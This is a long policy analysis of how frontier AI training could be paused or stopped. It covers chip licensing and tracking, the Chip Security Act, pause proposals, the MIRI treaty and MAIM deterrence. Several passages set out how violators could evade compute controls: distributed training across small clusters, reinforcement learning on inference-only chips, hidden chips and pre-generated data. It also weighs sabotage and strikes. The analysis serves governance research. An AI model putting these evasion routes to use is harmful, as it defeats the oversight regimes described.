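The number of signatures needed to license the chips determines who can stop a run. If five states share control and all must sign, any one of them can stop every chip by refusing. If three must sign, it takes three refusals. If one signature is enough, each state can license its own chips and no other state can stop them. The United States and China would probably each want the power to stop the other's large runs, so each would have to give the other that power over its own large runs.

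Requiring every signature also makes accidental shutdowns likely. Suppose licences last a month and each of the five states independently signs on time 99% of the time. The chance of at least one missed signature in a year is about 45%. If only three of the five signatures are required, the chance of an accidental shutdown in a year is about one in eight thousand. A grace period would reduce the risk under either rule, but it would also give a violator more time. For a frontier run, requiring three of five seems the better compromise, unless two of the states would always sign for a third that broke the rules.

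### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring a form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (Cotton, 2025) in May 2025. It would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days. It would also have required the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have led to remote disabling.

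Nvidia objected to off-switches in chips and summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, and the company denied the allegation. If Chinese buyers expect an American off-switch, they have another reason to buy from domestic manufacturers, whose chips would not have one. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which excessively strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip development. Control through hardware also depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that concentration may not last.

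Lawmakers responded by narrowing the bill. A House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered for the defence bill in June, would give Commerce a year to require a way to detect diverted chips. On-site audits and inventories would count, so a chip might need no new technology. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

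*The Chip Security Act*, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote in support of the bill, claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The June wording is weaker: nothing in the Act directs the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, and the department keeps its other powers. The bill would not create an off-switch, as its supporters say, so it would not help anyone stop a training run.

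The Senate's defence bill included the Act by November. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers without endorsing them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed in early December to include the Act in the final package. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bills had changed very little. Congress still has to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century. If it does so this month and keeps the June timetable, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027.

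## Could a wide pause on frontier training be enforced?

A general pause would make every frontier training run unsanctioned. Enforcers would no longer have to judge whether a particular model was dangerous, but they would have to find every large run in the world, including runs by governments that agreed to the pause.

Proposals differ mainly in what they would stop. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down together. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, sets out four rules that the US government could impose alone. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would ban large training runs everywhere. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which the science magazine Nautilus describes as replacing chips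 that can train models with chips that can only run them.

| Design | What stops | Who checks | What a violator faces | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing steps | Progress faster than safety work can follow | Independent reviewers inside each company | Mainly bad publicity until governments legislate | No set date |
| AI Futures' options | At first all frontier training in the US, later most of it | Auditors with wide access to company systems | Penalties set by the US government | Officials relax the limits, or China comes close to overtaking |
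| MIRI agreement | Runs above 10^24 FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Inspectors and intelligence agencies of a coalition led by the US and China | Sanctions, visa bans, loss of chip supplies and, in the last resort, coercion | When developers can build superintelligence safely, perhaps after decades |
| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train frontier models | Governments, through a chip census and monitoring of factories | Loss of the other side's restraint | After about ten years |

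### When competitors agree to slow down

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* summarises Amodei's plan in three steps. Companies would first let independent safety reviewers work inside them. The industry in democratic countries would then coordinate its safety standards, and governments would eventually reach global agreements. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with the call to slow down, but President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

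According to the article, commercial rivals are unlikely to restrain themselves for long. Scientists showed restraint at the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep DNA research from getting ahead of knowledge of its risks, but they were not competing for customers. Pressure to catch up with Airbus, by contrast, led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max.

Competitors that agree to slow down may also break the law. The first step, inviting reviewers, raises few legal problems because a company can do it without consulting its rivals. Coordinated standards are riskier because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a deal among competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. Executives who make such a deal risk up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

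Good intentions are a weak defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The EU treaties expressly forbid competitors from agreeing to limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875m for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

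Whether an agreement between AI companies would survive an antitrust challenge depends largely on its terms. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised one another not to release a better model before June, they would have little chance in court. If they agreed that every training cluster had to pass a test of network isolation, a judge would be more likely to weigh the safety benefits against the harm to competition. But such a test would delay only the companies that failed it, so it might not slow the industry much.

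Governments can remove the legal problem. A company that slows down because a law requires it is not conspiring with anyone, and American law generally protects competitors that lobby together for such a law. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. An administration that opposes a slowdown is unlikely to offer that protection, so the second step of Amodei's plan probably has to wait for the government too.

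Suspicion about motives makes the problem worse. Anthropic had already raised the idea of a global pause in June 2026, on condition that companies in several countries stopped together under rules everyone could verify. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* reports that some in the industry and the White House saw the company's warnings as a way to slow its rivals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1tn. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but an antitrust court would ask who gained from the agreement.

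### A halt imposed by Washington

The first of the four options from AI Futures Project is a temporary halt. Frontier companies could use their chips only for inference for outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. Auditors could check this fairly easily, because any other work on the chips would be a violation. The halt would also cost companies less than switching off their clusters, since they would still earn money from existing models. The group thinks the government could order the halt today with almost no preparation.

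A company could evade the halt by generating training data before the halt began. It could also have an outside firm produce data with its models and buy the data back later. The proposal would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' conversations. Auditors with the access of a privileged employee would check compliance, although interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

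The second option lets some training resume. Each company would devote perhaps 70% of its computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else, including training. On 100,000 chips, the 116-day run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take more than six years. But a company with a million chips could still finish it in under eight months, so a percentage limit slows each company's training without capping the size of its runs.

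Regulators would struggle to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable. AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by making companies publish the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost and give the benefit to its competitors. If the rules required too much openness, companies might keep their best code out of the experiments and learn less about the models they actually use. The group would start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

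The third option, an alternative to these quotas, would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The delay matters a great deal if each model quickly helps to build a better one but hardly at all if progress is slow, so people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development might accept the rule. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, which sounds harder than counting chips.

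The fourth option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as an irreversible takeover by AI, and the government might allow 1% a month. If three companies stayed at that limit, the combined risk would pass 40% in about 17 months. The group admits this is enormously high, but its illustrative figure for progress at full speed is 75%. Such numbers are guesses, and officials could pressure the assessors to punish a company they disliked. A quota of computing power leaves less room for favouritism because it applies to everyone equally.

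A halt in one country could not last long. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, and it would let those companies speed up again if China was about to take the lead. Scher and colleagues expect a US-only pause to gain around six months. The estimates differ partly because AI Futures Project believes Chinese companies depend on copying American models and algorithms, and so would also slow down during a halt.

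### A treaty limit on every run

The MIRI agreement avoids this deadline because it is meant to cover the whole world. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Renting the chips for a 10^22 FLOP run costs only about $17,000, so many university laboratories would have to apply.

Owners of clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about two ordinary servers, would have to move their chips to sites where inspectors could check what the chips were doing or confirm that they were off. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but need four years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore easily evade the approval rule, but it would take years to break the ban.

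An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could change the thresholds. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This ban is perhaps the most intrusive part of the agreement, because a scientist can work on a new training algorithm without a special building or a large power supply. Enforcing it would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and would probably miss a small group that kept quiet.

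### Chips that cannot train

The hardwired pause would enforce the ban partly through chip hardware. During training, a chip works backwards through the model to calculate corrections and then writes new weights. An inference-only chip would restrict these operations. In a strict version, the manufacturer would build an approved model's weights into the circuits, so the chip could not run any other model.

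Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who helped write the plan, explain in Mint that few companies now buy chips that run only one model, because such a chip loses much of its value when a better model appears. If the best model stayed the same for ten years, the chip would be a much safer purchase, so the pause would create a market for hardware that helps to enforce it.

Existing chips would stay under monitoring until factories had made enough inference-only chips to replace them. Scientists could keep using some of the old chips for declared, public research at internationally governed sites. Krueger (2026), who helped write the proposal, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that it doesn't depend on trusting China, because nobody could use a stolen or smuggled inference-only chip to advance the frontier.

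### Finding the chips

New chips are much easier to track than old ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and a single German firm, Zeiss, supplies all its mirrors. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that sales of these $400m machines are far easier to trace than sales of $40,000 chips. Governments could eventually stop the growth of the world's training capacity by halting production at ASML.

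China has tried to build the whole supply chain at home. Fithian told Nautilus that China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, mentions a more speculative danger, that someone could find a way to make AI chips without today's huge factories.

According to the same paper, chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Krueger claims that governments could locate more than 99.9% of them. Businesses do leave records when they buy expensive equipment, partly because they deduct the cost from their taxes. But the remaining 0.1% could matter. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, 0.1% would be 20,000. A government that gathered them in one cluster could complete 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours and 5 × 10^26 in 19 months. The missing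 chips would pose little danger if they were scattered among hundreds of owners who had forgotten about them.

*Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post that summarises a 2026 paper on hidden computing power, concludes that enforcement seems possible as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Deliberate concealment may raise that number. According to the paper, inspectors could not completely rule out a hidden site with even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

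Waiting for the old chips to fail would take too long. At the 9% annual failure rate assumed earlier, 39% would still work after ten years. Governments would have to collect or dismantle the remaining chips, and presumably compensate the owners.

A developer could also divide a run among many small sites. In principle, 63 clusters of 16 H100s could complete 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days without any cluster exceeding MIRI's cap, although slow connections would lengthen the run. *The Closing Window* lists distributed training among the developments that weaken governments' control and rates it difficult to reverse. Tracking chips looks like a better countermeasure than searching for large buildings, because dividing a run does not reduce the number of chips it needs.

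### Telling training from inference

A pause that allows inference gives violators an excuse for running a large cluster. In June, Anthropic said AI training was far easier to hide than a missile silo. Fithian is more optimistic because of the size of frontier runs. He told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and that China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI. A violator would have to pass off such a cluster as an inference service for months, and an inspector could ask for evidence of its customers and income. Both views may be right, since a run on 1,000 chips could be hidden in an ordinary cloud business even though one on 100,000 is hard to disguise.

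AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that states need no new technology to check frontier companies. Under its "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would walk freely around the companies and read internal messages and work logs. A large project would be difficult to hide from them, because hundreds of engineers would have to discuss it outside the channels inspectors read. But each company would expose its most valuable secrets to a rival power, and inspectors could visit only laboratories they knew about.

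Technical checks would reveal less, but they are not ready. Ansari found that engineers had barely examined the hardware mechanisms that policy proposals rely on, and Fithian agrees that the tools need more time. AI Futures Project expects that an international halt without preparation might force each country to temporarily shut down most of its AI chips, because neither side could prove what its chips were doing.

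A violator could use reinforcement learning to get around the hardwired pause, much as it can be used to get around a slower interconnect. If an inference-only chip could run any model, the violator could generate the model's attempts on legal chips and update the weights on a small hidden cluster. A chip limited to approved models would prevent this, since each update produces a new, unapproved model. But the violator could still use such a chip to generate text from an approved model, then train another model on that text.

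A training pause would slow progress but not stop it, because developers can also make AI systems more capable without training, by giving a finished model better tools or letting it work longer on each problem. *The Closing Window* rates this kind of inference scaling, along with new paradigms, as almost impossible to reverse.

### A limit that loosens every year

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same performance with less computation. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in five years would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is 24 times the EU's threshold. The 500-fold margin between MIRI's limit and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would disappear in about five years and eight months.

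The rate is very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, it could fall between 20-fold and 4,000-fold, and the margin could last less than four years or more than ten.

A pause would probably slow the fall in the compute needed for training, because researchers need large experiments to learn which ideas work in large models. The MIRI agreement would also restrict the research itself. If algorithms improved anyway, the council could lower the threshold, but each reduction would bring more small laboratories under the controls and make violations easier to hide.

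Detection would also become harder. If the number of chips needed for a training run fell by two-thirds each year, a run that now needs 100,000 chips would need only 10,000 after about two years, the point at which *Is a pause enforceable?* expects enforcement to become doubtful. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday think a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. A ten-year pause therefore seems realistic only if governments control most of the old chips within the first few years or slow research considerably.

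Chip production also shortens the time available. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two countries that keep adding computing power while they obey it. The more chips each has, the sooner it could overtake the frozen frontier in secret, and the less time the other would have to respond. An agreement therefore holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance. This is the paper's test for Plan A, a scenario from AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. The hardwired pause leaves more time to respond than a ban on training alone, because it stops the stock of training-capable chips from growing.

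### Rivalry between the United States and China

Neither country can impose a long pause on the other. Holliday told Nautilus that the hardwired plan assumes both want to stop, provided each can confirm that the other has. If one refused, the other could slow it by restricting its supplies, but probably not for ten years.

In Mint, Eichengreen and his two co-authors argue that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation without trust. As an invented example, suppose each year of mutual restraint is worth 1 to a government, while cheating is worth 3 in the first year and nothing afterwards, because the agreement collapses. A government that values each year at 90% of the one before gets 10 from honouring the agreement for good and only 3 from cheating. At 60%, honouring it is worth only 2.5, so cheating is the better choice. The three admit that Washington and Beijing may not be patient enough.

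The argument also assumes there will be a next round. If a secret run produced a model that gave one country lasting military superiority, the other could not punish it afterwards. Monitoring would have to catch the run before it finished, as with any unsanctioned run whose owner expects a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal between the United States and China alone would last a couple of years before the next-closest country caught up.

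Public opinion in the United States has moved towards a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, although it also explains why a slowdown by one country fails. In the November elections, 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, which Krueger reads as a demand for a pause in AI development. He founded a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, and many people who voted against a data centre may only have been worried about their electricity bills.

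### The case against a pause

Opponents can agree that advanced AI is dangerous and still think a pause would make matters worse. If a cautious country stops and a reckless one carries on, the reckless one will end up with the most powerful models. AI Futures Project replies that American companies protect their models too poorly to keep a lead over China by racing. It says the companies could use a slower pace to improve their security, and might even reach superhuman AI with a larger lead. This is a fairly good argument for pausing for a few months, but a pause of several years would give Chinese developers time to find their own algorithms.

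A long pause would also delay any benefits that better models could bring, such as new medicines. In the meantime, people would die of diseases that a later model might have helped to cure. Scher and colleagues accept this as a downside. The hardwired pause proposal responds that people could keep using existing models and that some research could continue at approved sites. This response is convincing if most of the benefit will come from using today's models better, but much less so if it depends on models that don't exist yet.

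Enforcement would concentrate power. An authority that decides which models may run on every new chip could favour particular companies or suppress models its government dislikes. The article in Mint warns that developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevent it. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule but consider the current course riskier. That comparison depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% has much less reason to accept a worldwide inspectorate than someone who puts it at 50%.

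The pause might also never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that capabilities could jump when governments lift the limits, because developers could then use everything they had learned in the meantime. Governments that foresaw the jump might keep extending the pause. AI Futures Project similarly worries that an agreement could collapse and leave a lot of spare computing power available for training. Raising the limits in small steps would soften the jump if the pause ended in an orderly way, but would not help if the agreement collapsed.

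The history of arms control partly supports both sides. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. But North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it and tested a bomb. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for about two decades. That treaty had no inspections, so its failure is more a warning against relying on promises than a reason to reject a verified pause.

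The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* is more pessimistic. It argues that nobody can recall knowledge that has spread and that governments should instead control the most dangerous uses of AI. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, the company said that rival systems could already reproduce the weakness that had alarmed officials. But controlling uses is not obviously easier, because anyone with a copy of a model can misuse it, while only a few organisations can train at the frontier.

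### Preparing without pausing

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues stand between the two camps, because they are not certain that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh its drawbacks but want the US government to be able to order one. They also fear that an unprepared government would respond to public anger with crude measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

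Their recommendations must pass five tests. Each should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and have little downside if the danger never appears. It should not put careful laboratories or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone could easily misuse. The 23 measures that pass include more openness about how far companies have automated their own research, more expertise in government, and faster development of tools to verify agreements.

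If a slowdown became necessary, the government would first define the level of automated AI research that posed a severe risk. Companies that exceeded that level would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. This approach is much milder than a ban, and it could fail if a company found the riskiest research more valuable than the incentives.

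AI Futures Project wants similar preparation but also suggests a trial in which companies devote 5% to 20% of their computing power to published safety research. It would have the government choose auditors and settle their access in advance. Such trials would show whether auditors can tell one kind of work from another, which planning alone cannot establish.

Preparation can also make an agreement harder to reach. Fist and colleagues propose extending the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. China might take this as an attempt to win the race and refuse to negotiate, or speed up its own chip production. Verification tools carry less of this risk, because both countries could use them.

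Some preparation has to start before anyone decides on a pause. Chips are easiest to register at the factory, and every month of sales without a register adds to the number of chips that inspectors would later have to find. A register of new chips would cost little compared with the chips themselves and would help enforce export controls even if no pause ever came.

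## What happens when suspension fails?

Suppose a company uses 100,000 of its own chips to train a model far above an agreed limit. It ignores an order to stop, and its government turns inspectors away and posts soldiers at the gate. No cloud provider can lock the company's account, and the local utility won't cut its power. Other states can still make the run more expensive, interfere with it secretly, or threaten to use force.

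### Pressure from outside

Sanctions on individuals can freeze their foreign assets and stop them from travelling. They might work better in AI than in most industries because so few people can do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. In a LessWrong post about countries outside the proposed treaty, MIRI's governance team argues that researchers who cross the treaty's red lines should risk arrest even if they move to a non-member state. It also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue project to hire. But a government that protects a rogue project can also stop its researchers from leaving, and the sanctions would then punish people who have no choice.

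Sanctions on a whole state do more damage but usually take longer to work. The economist Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues studied about 200 cases from the twentieth century and judged roughly a third of them at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape thought they had counted far too many successes. Sanctions that take years to work can't interrupt a 116-day run, so they are probably most useful as a threat made before the run begins.

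Denying a state spare parts and software support barely slows chips that already work. The denial matters more if the state later loses its chips, because it can't easily replace them.

The host state could end the run by seizing the hardware. It won't do so while it supports the operator, but sanctions may persuade it to, especially if other governments say exactly what it must do to have them lifted. MIRI's team would add inducements, such as access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved work. A seizure by the host would also preserve the evidence and avoid a fight with its soldiers.

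Covert disruption is faster but unreliable. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack disabled 11% of a 100,000-chip cluster on the first day, a 116-day run would take about 130 days. Corrupting the model would set the developer back only to its last good checkpoint, provided it noticed the damage. *Refining MAIM* also gives a first-hand account of tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed development but never stopped it, though the sample was small.

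### What the MIRI agreement would allow

The later articles of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues deal with states that refuse to stop. Under Article XI, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the dispute continues, the treaty's Executive Council can call a challenge inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. The whole process might take two or three weeks. By comparison, the IAEA's Board took until September 2026 to report its June 2025 finding against Iran to the Security Council.

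Article XII lets a member act against any state, inside or outside the treaty, on credible evidence that the state is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the rules. Except in emergencies, the member should try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before taking Protective Actions, which range from cyber operations and the seizure of chips to military strikes on hardware. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must limit harm to civilians where practical. It must also publicly explain its purpose, identify its targets, and say what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or use the action to overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

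Most treaties leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues prefer to state them openly because they think this makes deterrence more effective and lets the treaty set limits on force. MIRI's *Summary* adds that states frightened of superintelligence may attack each other with or without a treaty, and that the agreement is meant to avert this by giving them alternatives.

The Council decides by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so each can block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. Article XII partly avoids this problem by letting members act without the Council's prior approval. But the Council reviews the action afterwards, and an attacker with a Council seat could veto any criticism. The treaty therefore does little to settle a dispute between the two countries most able to break it.

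Article XII also depends on the purpose of a run, which is harder to observe than its size. A run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-R1's, would be four times the treaty's limit, but its owner could plausibly deny that it was aimed at superintelligence. Some members might consider the run grounds for a strike, while others would see an ordinary commercial model.

A state that left the treaty could still face force. Article XV requires a year's notice, during which the state must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. If it later pursues superintelligence, it can face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest that members could instead keep important clusters in third countries, where others could confiscate them if the owner withdrew.

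### Acting against countries that never joined

MIRI's team believes a coalition can succeed without every country, as long as it controls the chip supply. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, a country outside the coalition would find it very hard to make advanced chips, and its existing chips would gradually fail or become obsolete. Members would bar their citizens and companies from funding, equipping or sharing expertise with a prohibited project anywhere. They would also ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that companies outside the treaty could not undercut those that obeyed it.

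This argument seems convincing for a country with few chips, but weaker for one that already has 100,000, because the run would finish before many of them failed. The team admits that such a state might rush to finish. Other states with their own hardware might then abandon the treaty and join the race if they doubted that anyone could stop the first state.

In a 2023 article for TIME, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development and said its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He expected superhuman AI built with current methods to kill everyone, so he thought states should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a war between countries, and he accepted some risk of nuclear war. He wanted governments to enforce the agreement against countries outside it and was not proposing private attacks on AI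 companies.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is hard to avoid for someone who shares his near-certainty of extinction and expects the strike to work. Someone who puts the danger at 5% would have to weigh that against the chance that the strike starts a war. Both would also need to know whether destroying one data centre would prevent the model from being trained or only delay it.

### Deterrence by threatened disruption

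In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. If one state tried to gain overwhelming power through superintelligence, its rivals would threaten to disable the project. They could start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, eventually, attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

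The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers don't attack because the victim could destroy them in return. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM relies on preventive sabotage rather than retaliation. MAIM would also apply to projects that break no law, because the trigger is the threat a project poses to rivals.

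IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims that readers of the proposal had confused. One is a prediction that states will behave as the proposal describes, and the other is a recommendation that they make the arrangement more stable. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is bad. For example, if China would sabotage an American project anyway, the United States would need to plan for it.

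*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) rests its defence of MAIM partly on this prediction. It says critics blame MAIM for dangers, such as poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, that any race to superintelligence would create. It argues that states would be frightened and tempted to attack in any case, so it is safer for them to discuss red lines in advance, agree on an order of escalation and give each other ways to verify what they are doing.

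### Would the threat deter anyone?

Several critics doubt that the threat of attack would deter a state from building superintelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates a critique he wrote with two colleagues at RAND. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state might also hope to finish building superintelligence before it was attacked, then use it to prevent an attack.

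Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection from the original RAND critique. A state loses about as much by giving up its project under threat as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails.

A simple calculation shows when this objection holds. Let V be the value a government places on finishing the AI model, K the cost of the run, and q the probability that disruption stops it. The government gains by continuing if (1 − q) × V is greater than K. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100 and K is 10. Disruption then has to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter the government. If continuing also brings sanctions that cost the government 30, a success rate above 60% is enough. But if the government values the model at 1,000, the rate must exceed 96% even with those sanctions.

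In the model, sanctions and disruption work better together than separately. Deterrence is also weakest when it matters most, because a government that expects its AI to bring world dominance will accept very poor odds. MIRI's essay similarly argues that sabotaging the project would only delay it, so a credible deterrent would need to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to start a war.

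Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't make a rival stop. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research, and might avoid the riskiest methods. If it fortified its data centres and rejected inspections, others would learn more about its intentions. This is a reasonable case for expecting some delay, but delay achieves much less than deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly considers it implausible that such threats could halt AI progress permanently.

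### Red lines and misread intentions

A deterrent threat works only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares the problem to salami slicing, because a developer can approach the line through many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. MIRI's essay adds that a foreign government could hardly measure those steps from outside. The government could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but it would need the inspections to know when the threat applied.

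Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the exact limit by taking down the power grid. The comparison is not very reassuring, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while rivals get no such signal when a laboratory goes from automating 70% of its research one month to 75% the next.

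MIRI's essay would therefore draw the line much earlier, at chip production or at the large clusters needed for frontier training. States can observe the construction of a cluster more easily than they can judge how autonomous the research inside it is. But a line that early would rule out many useful models, and states may be less willing to fight over a chip plant or a cluster than over a superintelligence.

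States could also misread early attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use small disruptions to communicate their growing alarm, but they also say MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it. Anonymous sabotage can slow a project without making clear what the victim should change. The victim may blame the wrong country or mistake the attack for the start of a larger war. Mazarr and his colleagues feared that constant suspicion would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

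The risk of retaliation is another reason to doubt the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 US policy review left open a nuclear response to severe cyberattacks. If Chinese leaders believed the United States might respond this way, they might let it build superintelligence rather than attack an American data centre. The risk of retaliation is much smaller when the target is a weak state with no nuclear-armed ally, but such states are the least likely to have a frontier cluster.

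### What survives a strike

A strike on a large data centre could destroy most of its chips in minutes. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier sites are vulnerable because their size and heat make them hard to put underground. Mazarr has doubts about hitting the hundreds of targets that make up a country's entire AI industry. Stopping one run requires hitting far fewer targets, because most of the chips it uses are probably at one or a few sites.

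After a strike, the developer may still have a checkpoint elsewhere. If the strike came on day 89 of the 116-day run, 27 days of training would remain. Another cluster of 100,000 chips could finish it in that time, and one of 20,000 chips would need 135 days, provided its interconnect were good enough. The strike would end the run only if the developer had no other large cluster and could not get one.

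Rebuilding can also be quick. The AI company xAI said it built its first 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis in 122 days. Few countries could rebuild that fast after an attack, and none could do so without chips. Cutting off the chip supply would therefore make a strike much more effective. Without a cut-off, the attackers might risk a war for a delay of a few months.

Few working data centres have been attacked. In March 2026, drone strikes reportedly damaged Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Amazon does not appear to have published how much work they moved. A bank with a recent backup in Europe could presumably restart there within hours, but a customer whose only copy of its data was in a damaged building had to wait for repairs.

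A cloud customer that runs a finished model would be more like the bank, because it could restart from a copy of the weights on a few rented servers. A large training run is much harder to move. If the run is hosted in a commercial cloud, a strike would also destroy other customers' work, and those customers might include hospitals and local government.

States can prepare for attack by dispersing their chips, burying some of them or keeping spare capacity. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid these measures because rivals may see them as escalation. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and deterrence would be dangerously unstable.

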